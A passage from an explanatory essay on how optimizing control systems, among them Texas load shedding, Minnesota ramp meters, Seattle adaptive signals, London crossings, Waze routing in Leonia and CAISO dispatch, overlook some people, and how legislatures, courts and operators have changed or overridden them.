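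An earlier working paper from the project, published by The Rockefeller Foundation, reported a much larger gap, with 47% of people in high-minority areas losing power compared with 10% to 11% in white areas. It used a rougher correction for snow and a cut-off not calibrated against utility data, so the later figures deserve more trust. But the older claim of "more than four times" had already spread, and the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* (2023) repeated it two years after the storm.

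**Where other studies disagree.** Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, found that both low-income and minority groups in the Houston area had more severe and longer outages. In a 2021 preprint of the study, median income was $40,853 in the worst-hit areas and $56,429 across the county. Both studies may be right, since one covered a single county and the other the whole state. They also measured different things, as the Houston study inferred outages from falls in local activity, which could also reflect people leaving home or staying indoors.

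Surveys support a racial gap in outages, but its size varies between them. In one that Shah et al. cite, 72% of Black and Latino respondents lost power at some point, compared with 66% of white respondents. Another, which the National Center for Disaster Preparedness describes, found that Black households had 1.7 times the odds of an outage lasting at least 24 hours. The results may differ because most Texans lost power at some point, but the long outages were less evenly distributed. A satellite that passes once a night is more likely to detect a long outage than a short one.

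Nobody has established what caused the gap, and Shah et al. deliberately make no causal claim. Judging by their figures, sparing critical circuits, the most obvious explanation, seems to have been a minor factor. Having a critical facility in the area lowered the odds of an outage by 16%. Even if every white area had one and no minority area did, the odds in minority areas would be only about 1.2 times as high as in white areas. The actual odds, based on the 33% and roughly 18.5% figures, were about 2.2 times as high. This calculation may understate the rule's effect, because the rule spares a hospital's own circuit, which may not cover the whole census area around it.

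Location probably explains more. The outages were concentrated in southern and eastern counties, where more minority residents live, and the link with race changed substantially when the researchers accounted for county. They saw no clear pattern on the map within Houston's county. Possible explanations include where power lines and plants failed, how well utilities had maintained local equipment, and how ERCOT divided the cuts.

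A cost-minimizing plan can produce a disparity that no official intended or even knew about, and geography alone might be enough to cause it. *Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* (2024) simulates a Texas grid in which two regions, in the north and west, bear most of the lost power. Indigenous residents lose 2.52% of their supply, compared with 1.22% for the average Texan. Putting equity into the objective reduced their share of the burden more effectively than constraints alone did.

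### The gas facilities nobody had listed

Texas utilities also cut off some of their own fuel supply. Many gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors run on electricity, and much of the state's electricity comes from gas. Suppose a utility cuts 100 MW of demand, including 2 MW used by compressors that deliver gas to a 50 MW power plant. Demand falls by 100 MW, but the grid also loses 50 MW of generation, so the operator has to order more cuts, which may shut down more compressors.

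Oncor began the storm with 35 gas facilities on its list of critical customers, The Texas Tribune reported. Companies had to fill in a form to get on the list, and executives of major gas companies told legislators they hadn't known the form existed. As plants ran short of fuel, the head of the state utility commission phoned Oncor repeatedly to ask it to restore power to particular sites. Each time, Oncor had to cut off someone else to free the power. It added 168 facilities that week. The list eventually reached 795, according to *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout*. The list at another utility, AEP Texas, grew from 11 to 171.

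The causal evidence is stronger here than for the racial gap, because engineers can trace how a compressor without power reduces the flow of gas. In *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), FERC reported preliminary findings that load shedding "partially contributed" to the fall in gas production. It could not determine the exact extent, because the weather was also cutting power to gas sites at the same time.

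NERC traces the first freeze-related failures at gas wells to about 7 February, a week before ERCOT ordered any power cuts. The cuts made an existing shortage worse, but the timing is evidence against what the chair of the state's gas regulator told legislators, which was that the industry could have avoided any frozen equipment if its sites had kept their power.

Gas producers were left off the list, but they had two unusual advantages that a household with a breathing machine lacked. Their omission damaged the grid itself, so utilities found out within hours, and the producers' executives could get Oncor's chief executive on the phone.

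### Rooftop solar at the end of the line

A neutral technical limit can also affect neighbours who own identical equipment unequally. When a house exports solar power, it raises the voltage on its street's circuit, most of all at the far end. If the voltage gets too high, the solar inverter, which feeds the panels' output into the grid, has to reduce its output. Engineers call this curtailment.

Take a hypothetical circuit with two houses, each able to export 5 kW. Each kilowatt flowing through a section of line raises the voltage at the end of that section by 1 volt. The near house's power crosses one section and the far house's crosses two, so the rise at the far house is:

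rise = near export + 2 × far export

If both houses export fully, the voltage at the far house rises by 15 volts. Suppose the limit is a rise of 12. The rise at the near house is only 10 volts, so its inverter runs normally. The far house has to cut its exports to 3.5 kW, a loss of 30%. A controller that maximizes total solar output would produce the same split, because each kilowatt from the far house uses up twice as much of the voltage limit as one from the near house.

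| Rule | Near house | Far house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize total exports | 5.0 kW | 3.5 kW | 8.5 kW |
| Minimize the sum of squared losses | 4.4 kW | 3.8 kW | 8.2 kW |
| Equal exports | 4.0 kW | 4.0 kW | 8.0 kW |

Equal exports waste half a kilowatt. A better rule would keep the first split of exports but divide the payment equally, so that each household was paid for 4.25 kW and earned more than under equal exports. The near household would still earn less than it does now and might object that it hasn't broken any limit, but its exports account for 5 of the 12 volts at its neighbour's house. The utility could also guarantee every household a minimum export, or replace the line with a thicker cable if curtailment is frequent enough to justify the cost.

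The far household may never learn that this is happening. Its bill shows a smaller export payment for a sunny afternoon, much as it would if a cloud had passed.

### How missing data hides the harm

Averages can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a county has two neighbourhoods of equal size, and 10% of homes lose power in one and 50% in the other. The county average is 30%, the same as if both had lost 30%. Texas counties can have millions of residents, and county totals were the best outage data available to the public in 2021. Utilities know which circuits they switch off and when, but a spokesman for the state's utility commission told Skibell that the state didn't require them to report whom they had cut off or why.

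Better data can have gaps too. The satellite method works poorly in places with fewer than eight people per square mile, because there is too little light to measure. It also needs clear skies, and clouds covered between 37% and 68% of Texas on each night of the storm.

Complaints are a poor substitute for measurement, since they come only from people who know something is wrong and whom to tell. A blind pedestrian may not know that a junction has an accessible signal if it is too quiet to hear. Until July 2026, New York's inspectors didn't have to record the subject of a complaint about a signal or how they resolved it. The court now requires them to record both in a form that the monitor can analyse. Keeping these records costs little and would let the city see whether people are still reporting the same fault a year after it promised a fix.

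## How have people changed a controller's objective?

Protesters in Boston stopped a timetable before it took effect. A controller already in use is harder to change, because its operators can point to results and the people it serves well don't want to lose them. Minnesota's legislature, Seattle's city council and London's transport authority tried to change how existing traffic signals treat the people they delay. Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, tried to defend itself against navigation apps, over which it had no authority.

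### The queue that Minnesota's engineers didn't count

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a motorway entrance that limits the rate at which vehicles join. The transport researcher David Levinson explains its two purposes in Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring*. The meter spaces out merging cars, which smooths traffic and reduces crashes. It also keeps traffic heading for a bottleneck just below the bottleneck's capacity, so that the motorway doesn't jam.

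The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) first tested ramp meters in Minneapolis and Saint Paul in 1969, and by 2000 it had about 430. New lanes had become expensive and politically difficult, and meters were a cheap way to help existing lanes carry more traffic. But the region kept growing, and by the late 1990s drivers at some ramps were waiting 20 minutes or more.

According to Levinson, MnDOT's engineers did not see ramp delay as an important measure. They reasoned that if the motorway carried more vehicles at higher speeds with the meters on, fewer trips had to use slower roads, so total delay must have fallen.

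Faster motorway traffic doesn't show that ramp meters reduce total delay unless somebody also counts the wait on the ramp. Suppose the meters save 1,000 motorway drivers one minute each and make 40 drivers wait 20 minutes each. Total delay falls by 200 minutes. If the queue grows to 60 drivers, total delay rises by 200 minutes, even though the motorway drivers save just as much time. Even in the first case, 40 people lose 20 minutes every morning. In November 1999, MnDOT's chief ramp meter engineer told the Minneapolis Star Tribune that drivers with no faster route were people to "encourage to change jobs or change houses".

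That year Dick Day, a state senator from a rural community outside the metered area, proposed switching off every meter. The engineers believed this would be "catastrophic". To prevent a shutdown, MnDOT commissioned three University of Minnesota studies that would use simulations and existing data. In May 2000 the legislature ordered a shutdown anyway.

### How the shutdown worked

Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) describes the test, which cost $651,600. The consultants collected data with the meters on from 11 September to 15 October 2000, focusing on four representative corridors and some parallel main roads. On 16 October MnDOT set every meter to flashing yellow, as it normally did outside peak hours, and left them that way until 8 December. The consultants skipped the first week while drivers adjusted. Traffic cameras, message signs and crash response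 continued as usual, so only the meters changed.

The study was more independent of the people who ran the meters than of their employer, MnDOT. Levinson writes that it excluded many of MnDOT's ramp meter engineers, and that it excluded the university researchers because MnDOT had funded them. But MnDOT was the client, and it set up the two committees that advised on choosing the consultants and the measures. The arrangement seems to have worked, since the measures included the ramp waits that the engineers had disregarded.

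Reported lengths of the shutdown differ because they refer to different periods. Levinson says the legislature required at least four weeks. The consultants collected data for five weeks, and the meters were off for nearly eight. Cambridge Systematics says the December date was meant to let the test finish before the holiday shopping season. Levinson says officials extended the test for bad weather, and then again because no catastrophe had happened. By that point MnDOT couldn't go back to its old settings and had no new ones ready.

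### What happened when the meters went off

| Measure | Change without meters |
|---|---|
| Average traffic volume on motorways | 9% lower |
| Vehicle-miles travelled on motorways in peak conditions | 14% lower |
| Motorway travel time, peak period | 22% longer (2.5 minutes over about nine miles) |
| Average wait at a metered ramp | Down from 2.3 minutes to almost nothing |
| Unpredictability of motorway travel time | 91% higher |
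| Peak-period crashes, adjusted for season | 26% higher |

Some sources report that traffic fell by 9% and others by 14%, and both are right. The number of vehicles fell by an average of 9%. The distance that vehicles covered in peak conditions, called throughput in the study, fell by 14%, because the loss of smooth merging did the most damage in those conditions.

Another discrepancy is a mistake in MnDOT's summary of the results, *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, which gives a 7% fall in motorway speed. The consultants found a fall of 7 miles per hour. Drivers had been averaging about 45 mph, so their speed fell by roughly 16%, which fits a 22% longer journey much better.

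The 22% figure is the best known, but it overstates the meters' benefit because it excludes waits on the entrance ramp. Without meters, an average driver on the test corridors lost 2.5 minutes on the motorway and saved 2.3 minutes at the entrance, a net loss of 12 seconds. Across the whole region, the consultants estimated that meters saved only about 25,000 hours of ordinary travel time a year, compared with 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay. Drivers had a point when they said that the meters didn't make their usual commute much faster, and the case for the meters was that they made travel more predictable and safer.

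Whether drivers gained also depended on how far they travelled. On the study's averages, meters saved about 17 seconds per mile of motorway. A driver who waited the average 2.3 minutes at a meter had to go about 8 miles to break even, and one who waited 20 minutes would have needed 72. Levinson and Lei Zhang likewise found in their own analysis of the shutdown that meters helped long trips most and could make short ones slower. Only 54% of peak travellers on the test corridors routinely met a working meter. Some of the others started beyond the metered area, so they got a faster motorway without queuing. They probably included commuters travelling into the city from Day's district.

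The 26% rise in crashes is adjusted for the season. The consultants counted 261 peak-period crashes on metered motorways with the meters on and 476 with them off, an increase of 82%. But crashes normally rise in late autumn as the days shorten and the weather worsens, and judging by past years, 377 would have happened anyway. The 476 crashes are 26% more than that. If the autumn of 2000 was worse than usual, the 26% overstates the effect, and no motorway still had its meters on for comparison. The types of crash do suggest that turning the meters off had an effect. According to MnDOT, sideswipes tripled while rear-end crashes rose by 15%, as one would expect if cars were merging in bunches.

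Cambridge Systematics estimated that the meters had a net benefit of $32 million to $37 million a year, even though they increased fuel use by 5.5 million gallons.

### The meters return with a limit

Most drivers in the surveys thought traffic had got worse without the meters, but support for modifying MnDOT's system rose from 60% to 70% during the shutdown. People wanted faster meters, fewer of them and shorter hours.

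MnDOT switched the ramp meters back on in December 2000 at their fastest rate, which kept queues short. In 2002 it introduced a system that limits waits to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between motorways. The system must also keep queues from backing up onto neighbouring roads, and it runs the meters only when congestion requires them.

The controller still aims to keep the motorway flowing, but it must now hold waits to four minutes. MnDOT therefore had to start measuring waits, which its engineers had ignored. Nobody should now lose 20 minutes so that other people can drive faster, but short trips still do worse than long ones. At a saving of 17 seconds a mile, a driver who waits the full four minutes breaks even only after about 14 miles.

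Levinson reports that neither Day nor MnDOT's staff were entirely happy with the outcome, and that residents seemed happier than before.

### Mercer Street's missing pedestrians

In spring 2017 the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) installed SCOOT, a signal-control system that minimizes vehicle delays and stops, on Mercer Street, a main route to the I-5 motorway. SDOT's *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017) told residents that the walk signal no longer came on automatically because showing it in every cycle, whether or not anyone was waiting, would be inefficient.

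Residents noticed that walk times had become shorter, and that the walk signal ended long before the green light did for cars travelling alongside. Packer (2019), in *The $10 Million Plan for Adaptive Signals on Denny Way*, explains that the system had to give pedestrians a minimum countdown and gave them no more than that. This outcome is similar to the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

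SDOT fixed part of this about two months after the launch, without changing the controller's objective. According to its *More Time to Walk along Mercer* (2017), staff added between 8 and 33 seconds of walk time at six junctions.

But nobody could tell how much waiting remained, because SDOT did not measure pedestrian delay, according to The Urbanist (2018), a local news site. The article observed that "it's easy to achieve positive results if you don't measure the negatives". SDOT's early figures for drivers were mixed. Another article in The Urbanist says that eastbound trips became 18 seconds faster in the morning and 2.7 minutes faster in the evening, while westbound trips became slower. It also says that pedestrians were waiting more than three minutes to cross. The Urbanist was a founding member of a coalition that campaigned against the signals, so its pedestrian figure deserves some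 caution, but SDOT had no figure of its own to compare it with.

### A budget condition and its loophole

In a planning document, Seattle Neighborhood Greenways, which led the campaign, proposed using the autumn 2018 budget to stop the spread of adaptive signals until the signals could prioritize people walking, cycling and using public transport. The group's allies included the city's Pedestrian Advisory Board.

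In November of that year, the council agreed. Packer (2018), in *Transportation Budget Sails Through City Council with Only Minor Tweaks*, reports that SDOT could not go ahead with any adaptive signal system until it presented a plan to better detect these travellers and integrate them into the signal cycles.

The condition required only a plan, though, not a working detector. By December 2019 SDOT was preparing adaptive signals for Denny Way, a few blocks south of Mercer, at a cost of about $9.8 million. About $2 million of that came from the company renovating a nearby arena, which had to reduce the effects of its event traffic. SDOT planned to pilot a system for detecting surges of pedestrians, but the technology wasn't ready. It said it did not expect pedestrians' waits to change at peak times. Packer watched people cross Denny Way at Westlake Avenue, where a pedestrian who missed the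 roughly 10 seconds of walk time waited another 70.

By then SDOT was reporting that evening drivers on Mercer saved an average of 8.6 minutes on the way to I-5, but the city was still not publishing pedestrians' losses.

### The 2021 signal policy

SDOT's own managers later went further than the council had. Emery, Chang and Rasmussen (2021), in *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing*, admit that engineers had long valued vehicle throughput "at the expense of vulnerable users". SDOT worked on the policy with a group that included advocacy organizations and members of the city's advisory boards. It changed three settings:

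- **Automatic walk signals.** Signals in the city's denser districts, about 65% of the total, should show a walk signal in every cycle without a button press.
- **Cycle length.** The longest permitted cycle ranges from 90 seconds downtown to 180 in industrial areas. Because a pedestrian never waits longer than one cycle for an automatic walk signal, this also caps the wait.
- **Walking speed.** The assumed speed falls from 3.5 to 3 feet per second (about 0.9 metres per second), which gives pedestrians 20 seconds instead of 17 to cross a 60-foot road.

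The first change reverses the position that SDOT had defended on Mercer Street. But the policy has many exceptions. SDOT can keep push buttons where fewer than 25 pedestrians an hour cross, or where automatic signals would delay buses by more than 20 seconds per cycle. It applies the policy gradually, as it installs, alters or retimes signals or when residents ask. The caps on cycle length are also loose enough that the 80-second cycle that Packer's figures imply at Westlake Avenue would already have complied.

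### What Seattle measured afterwards

SDOT tested its more ambitious ideas in the University District and described them to its federal funder in *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025). Cameras at a junction next to a light rail station counted pedestrians over five-minute periods. When more people were crossing, the controller was meant to stop all vehicles more often during the next five minutes to let them cross. This would have given pedestrians some of the influence over signal timing that cars already had.

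The cameras detected pedestrians, but the controller couldn't handle their data alongside its other tasks, and the lights kept failing into flashing mode. When the grant ended in July 2025, seven years after the council set its condition, SDOT had not completed the evaluation and the city still couldn't make the lights respond to pedestrians.

SDOT also installed a simpler adaptive system at six signals nearby. The average trip became 9 seconds faster northbound and 20 seconds faster southbound. SDOT calculated that benefits would exceed costs by 29 to 1 over five years, counting only people in cars and trucks. Results for buses were mixed, and southbound morning buses took 40 seconds longer over a third of a mile.

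The evaluation was supposed to check that pedestrian delay stayed the same. SDOT concluded that it could not measure this "in any meaningful way", because every traffic signal in the area now gave pedestrians a walk signal automatically. This reasoning is wrong because an automatic walk signal guarantees pedestrians a turn in each cycle, but they still wait longer if the adaptive system lengthens the cycle. SDOT was already extracting cycle times from the same monitoring software, so it could at least have estimated the change.

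The report's summary also claims that automatic walk signals led to fewer safety conflicts than the camera system. But SDOT lists conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles among the things it could not measure, so this claim has little support. Automatic walk signals are still probably the better choice for now, since they don't depend on a camera or a controller that keeps failing.

Pedestrians in the University District therefore have a firmer guarantee than they did in 2017, but SDOT still doesn't count their waiting time when it calculates how well its signals perform. The report doesn't cover Mercer Street or Denny Way, so it doesn't show whether people there wait less.

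### London's change from within

TfL voluntarily tried letting crossings rest on green for pedestrians as part of its own plan to encourage walking. According to *Green Person Authority*, engineers began with two crossings on bus-only roads, where the risk was lowest, then tested nine sites in 2018. Some of those sites gave pedestrians more than a minute of continuous green, but the data on how people behaved were inconclusive, and TfL switched four of them off.

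In the 18-site trial that began in 2021, surveyors counted how many people obeyed the signals before and after the change. Pedestrian compliance rose by an average of 13%, and drivers ran red lights about as often as before, except at sites with the "revert at max" setting that TfL then abandoned.

TfL (2022) announced that the trial gave pedestrians 56 extra minutes of green a day, but the London blogger diamond geezer (2022) pointed out that this figure covers only 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. The extra time is about 8% of those 12 hours.

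Extra green time is also a proxy for the benefit to pedestrians, since it helps only those who arrive when the light would otherwise have been red. TfL's better measure is time saved, which totalled 1.3 hours a day across all pedestrians at an average crossing. If 1,000 people use a crossing each day, as diamond geezer assumed for one site, each saves about 5 seconds. That is still worthwhile, because the change barely slowed traffic.

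The blogger lived near one of the 18 crossings, on Devons Road, and in dozens of visits never saw it hold its green for pedestrians. The green figure lasted six seconds, and then the lights changed to green for traffic even when there was none. In one five-minute period they switched back and forth nine times for a single pedestrian. TfL says that a manager checked every site in person at the start. One person's observations can't overturn a trial, but they expose a weakness in its main measure. A crossing that kept switching like this would stop cars when nobody was crossing and still add to the total of extra green time.

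The design only suits some streets. TfL's engineers approved it for general use under these conditions:

- no more than 150 cyclists an hour
- a speed limit of 30 mph or less
- 85% of drivers travelling below 35 mph

Another recommendation was to concentrate on crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in 12 hours, because busier sites gained much less. Speed matters because the detectors must register a vehicle early enough for the lights to change before it arrives. The cycling limit is a response to the trouble at Bishopsgate, and TfL has considered adding detectors for cyclists.

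These limits make the change easy to defend because no one loses much by it. They also exclude the busy roads where pedestrians probably wait longest.

TfL did not expand green-by-default crossings quickly after the successful trial. It said in 2022 that adding sites depended on a long-term funding deal with the government. *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings* (Ames, 2025) reported 21 working sites in March 2025 and a programme to deliver 14 more, but Lancefield gave a total of 18 in May 2026. TfL may have switched some off, or the later figure may repeat the size of the original trial. The milder setting, which responds at once to a button press, has spread much further, perhaps because vehicles still have a green light by default.

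### A town with no say over the software

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reported that navigation apps such as Waze regularly sent thousands of cars a day through the town, which had 18 police officers. The police chief, Tom Rowe, told the Butler Eagle that the apps chose faster routes without necessarily considering where those routes went. The apps' objective omits the people who live along a shortcut, who aren't the app's customers on that trip.

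The town couldn't change what Waze optimized, so it tried to limit which roads Waze could use. From January 2018 it closed 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours, with fines of $200. Waze altered its map to show the closures, so in effect a local law constrained a private company's software. Rowe called the company "extremely cooperative".

The closures seem to have worked at first. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reported calmer traffic, along with complaints from small businesses about lost customers. Leonia's attorney later said the borough had never enforced the closures, according to *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid* (News 12 New Jersey). If so, the signs and the altered map may have been enough to calm traffic.

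The closures failed in court. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia on her commute, sued within days, and the state's transport department joined the case in June. The judge struck down the ordinances that August because they affected traffic on Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had not obtained the department's approval (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). AP's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers* reported that the town would try to reverse the ruling. Meanwhile, the town had to take down its signs and tell the app companies that the streets were open again, according to CBS News.

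Leonia passed revised ordinances within weeks and sought approval. After an appeal court asked for a fuller review, the state's transport commissioner rejected them in October 2020. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld her decision in the last ruling, *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

Leonia's evidence was part of the problem. The town relied heavily on a 1998 traffic report, which predates the apps, and did not supply the engineer's certificate that the law required. The state's counts indicated that cars leaving the highways to reach the bridge weren't the cause of Leonia's rush-hour traffic, which contradicts what Rowe had said about the apps. The court didn't settle whether the state or Rowe was right, because it only had to decide whether the commissioner had acted reasonably. Waze could have counted the drivers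 it sent through Leonia, but the town had no way to make the company provide those figures.

The legal test also worked against residents. Leonia had asked the state to correct software that favoured fast journeys, but the commissioner had to consider whether the ordinances served "safety and the expedition of traffic on the public highways". Under that test, quiet streets count only as far as they make roads safer or traffic faster.

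The town's loss was not clearly unjust. Reserving publicly funded streets for the people who live on them is hard to justify, and if every town near the bridge had done the same, the remaining roads would have had to carry all the traffic. That is a reason for a regional body to set limits on routing. The body would have to consider residents of every town as well as drivers.

### Who could force a change

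| | Who had the power to decide | Evidence they had | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | The state legislature | A shutdown that measured ramp waits, motorway traffic and opinion | Limits of four and two minutes on waits |
| Seattle | The council, through the budget, and then SDOT | Pedestrians' complaints, with no official count of their delay | Automatic walk signals and limits on cycle length |
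| London | TfL | Its own trial | About 20 crossings |
| Leonia | The state's transport commissioner and the courts | State traffic counts and an old local study | Nothing |

The drivers stuck on Minnesota's ramps were the most successful, and they had advantages that pedestrians lacked. They could vote for the legislature that controlled the meters, and a senator took up their cause. Enough of them were delayed for long enough that a newspaper put the story on its front page. Seattle's pedestrians had to bargain over a budget. Leonia's residents could vote for their council, but it had no power over Waze and too little over the town's streets.

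Evidence had less influence on the decisions to intervene than on what came next. Minnesota's legislature ordered the shutdown before anyone knew what its effects would be, and Seattle's council imposed its condition without a measurement of pedestrian delay. But if neither safety nor predictability had worsened during the shutdown, MnDOT would have struggled to bring the meters back.

In the three signal cases, the lasting change was a limit or a default setting, not a new weight for the people left out. Limits help only against extreme waits, but they are easier to check. Anyone with a watch can tell whether a meter holds them for more than four minutes, while a weight on pedestrian delay would be much harder for outsiders to verify.

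### Switching a system off to test it

A shutdown can show how people will react, which is hard to simulate. The result in Minnesota supported neither the engineers, who had predicted a catastrophe, nor Day, who had wanted the meters gone for good.

The method requires a safe state to fall back on. Minnesota's ramp meters had one, since drivers were already used to flashing yellow outside peak hours, but a grid operator can't stop dispatching power plants for eight weeks. Even with that fallback, the Minnesota test led to more crashes. The consultants recorded 99 more during peak periods than they would have expected in the weeks they measured.

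Shutting off a system also shows only how it compares with having no system. Minnesota didn't test a four-minute limit on waits, so the shutdown couldn't show how much of the meters' benefit would remain under that limit. MnDOT could have learned more by testing shorter waits in one corridor and leaving the meters on as usual in one or two others, which would have shown how much of the increase in crashes came from the weather.

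The choice of measures matters even more. In spring 2025 SDOT also turned off its adaptive signals in the University District for a week, then turned them back on. It timed cars and buses but not pedestrians waiting to cross, whereas Minnesota's consultants timed people waiting on the ramps as well as those on the motorway. SDOT compared only three weekdays in each week, which is very little data, but a longer test would still have left out the pedestrians.

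## Who can overrule the software while it runs?

Minnesota's legislature took months to get the ramp meters switched off, but when a power line overloads or a fire engine approaches a junction, someone has to override the controller within minutes or seconds. On the grid, that person is usually an operator on shift and sometimes a government official.

### What grid operators may do without asking

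North American grid operators can intervene without permission. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard, requires each company that runs high-voltage lines to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". Because this makes intervention a duty, an operator who sees trouble coming and waits for a manager's approval could be violating the standard.

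Those who receive an instruction have little room to refuse. In the original version of the standard, NERC required local utilities to obey even an order to cut off customers, unless obeying would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law. A utility that couldn't comply had to report this immediately so the operator could try something else.

Operators must also be able to show what they did. An earlier version lists the evidence NERC accepts, including dated logs and time-stamped voice recordings.

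Authority is of little use to operators who can't see what is happening. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from both countries found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed without the control room noticing. Its operators could have cut some demand around Cleveland to save the rest of the grid, but they didn't know they needed to. NERC now requires regional coordinators to let their control-room staff approve planned outages of their own monitoring and analysis tools. Those staff depend on the tools and should be able to postpone maintenance when the grid is under strain.

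### Changing the forecast in California

Staff at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) overrule their dispatch software every day. CAISO runs the grid for most of California and a real-time market that covers much of the western US. The fullest account of these overrides is the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), by CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring.

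Operators most often overrule the software by changing an input. If they enter a higher demand forecast, the software schedules more power. CAISO calls this imbalance conformance, and its critics call it load biasing. Operators use this method to correct errors in the model and to have spare plants ready for the evening, when solar output falls quickly and other plants have to replace it.

Between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, operators added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast in the market that runs every 15 minutes, and about 430 MW in the one that runs every five. The evening figure was about 400 MW lower than in 2023 and 2024, but the largest average morning adjustment rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025. No other area in the western market adjusts its 15-minute forecast so much or so often.

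An operator's change to the demand forecast can raise prices. In the two-plant grid from the discussion of dispatch, one 100 MW plant offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour and another at $60. At a demand of 95 MW, the cheaper plant can supply everyone and the price is $20. If an operator who distrusts the forecast adds 10 MW to it, the software has to schedule 5 MW from the expensive plant, and the price rises to $60. If buyers paid that price for all 95 MW, an hour's power would cost them $5,700 instead of $1,900.

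The operator could instead leave the forecast unchanged and order the expensive plant to produce 5 MW. The price would stay at $20, and the plant's owner would get an extra $40 per megawatt-hour to cover its offer. Buyers would pay $2,100 in total. Changing the forecast costs them far more, and the extra does not appear anywhere as the cost of an override.

The cheaper method isn't always better. If the grid really needs the second plant, a $60 price gives other generators a reason to run and large customers a reason to cut back, while a $20 price doesn't reflect the shortage. The actual effect in California is also much smaller than in the example, because buyers settle most purchases at day-ahead prices, which real-time adjustments don't change.

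### Orders outside the market

CAISO calls a direct order to a plant an "exceptional dispatch." Operators issue one when they think the software's plan won't deal with a particular problem, often because the model leaves something out. For example, they may tell a plant to start up and run at its minimum output to keep the voltage steady in one area.

CAISO operators log each of these orders with a reason. Federal regulators require CAISO to file two reports on them every month, under rulings that CAISO dates to 2009 and 2010. Anyone can therefore look up how often operators stepped in and the reasons they gave.

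| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from exceptional dispatch, as a share of demand | 0.34% | 0.41% |
| Payments to plants for starting up and running at minimum output | $7.7 million | $6.2 million |
| Payments to plants whose offers were above the market price | $0.9 million | $2.2 million |
| Total excess cost | $8.7 million | $8.4 million |

The operator recovers these payments from companies in the market through a charge called uplift, and customers ultimately pay most of it. The total was about 0.1% of the $8.45 billion that wholesale power cost in CAISO's area that year, but it can change sharply from month to month. CAISO reported uplift of $1.1 million for exceptional dispatch in November 2025 and $3.8 million in December.

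The monitor's report gives two growth rates for exceptional dispatch above plants' minimum output, 28% in one place and 145% in another. The 28% figure looks wrong, because the two components of this energy grew by 157% and 116%, and the total can't have grown by less than both. Much of the growth came from new plants. Testing them was the main reason operators logged for using power priced above the market, and wind farms of the SunZia project supplied over 60% of the cheaper component in the last quarter.

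Operators can also block the software's instructions before they reach anyone. They do this when a faulty sensor gives the model bad data, or when the model handles a type of plant badly, as it does with pumped storage. In 2025, 63% of the start-up, shutdown and similar instructions that operators blocked in CAISO's area would have shut a plant down. Operators can also discard an entire five-minute result, including its prices, and they did so about a third more often in 2025 than in 2024. The software can reject a result automatically too, for example if demand appears to halve from one interval to the next.

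### The monitor and the critics

The market monitor belongs to the organization it monitors, which is an obvious weakness. Federal rules reduce the problem by defining the monitor's job. According to CAISO's *December 2023 WEIM BOSR Meeting* (2023), the federal regulator's Order 719 requires a monitor to report on how the market performs, evaluate its rules and recommend changes. California's monitor does publish unwelcome findings. In its latest report, it calls CAISO's forecast adjustments an outlier and says they contribute to higher prices in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market on peak evenings.

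The most persistent outside critic is Powerex, which trades power for the Canadian utility BC Hydro. In comments on an earlier CAISO proposal, it argued that the adjustments were too regular to be corrections of random errors, and that operators were using them to make up for "systemic challenges" in the market. Powerex (2022) later called the growth in the adjustments a clear sign that the market's design was out of date.

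The company also says that when California's operators enter a higher forecast, the shared market may send them power that neighbouring areas will need a few minutes later. In another filing, Powerex pointed to three days in September 2021 when large adjustments to the forecast coincided with price spikes in several areas. Supply was also tight on those days, so high demand could have caused both. Supporters of Markets+, a rival western market, made a similar complaint about California's forecasts. RTO Insider's *Markets+ ‘Alert’ Covers CAISO’s Dual Roles as Market Operator, BA* reports CAISO's reply that it manages its several responsibilities with integrity and transparency.

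Powerex has a commercial interest in how California buys power, but the monitor's data support part of its case. The software already has a product that pays plants to keep spare capacity ready for forecast errors. In 2025, the price for capacity to increase output was above zero in only about 0.4% of 15-minute intervals in the areas that had passed a test of their own resources. The software was pricing spare capacity at almost nothing while operators were adding 1,400 MW to get more of it. Either the operators are too cautious or the product doesn't cover the risks that worry them. The second seems more likely, because the product covers only a short period ahead and some plants take hours to start.

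Even Powerex (2020) agreed that operators should be able to correct a forecast by hand, because letting the market run on bad information would be worse. It wanted automated tools to reduce the need for these corrections.

### The $9,000 price in Texas

In February 2021, Texas officials overrode the electricity price set by software because the software didn't account for load shedding. When utilities cut off customers, measured demand fell, so the software calculated that there was enough supply for the remaining customers and lowered the price.

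The same thing would happen in the two-plant grid. Suppose customers want 230 MW, the plants can produce 200, and the operator cuts off 40 MW of demand to keep a small margin. The software calculates the price from the remaining 190 MW and sets it at $60, although more than a sixth of demand is unserved.

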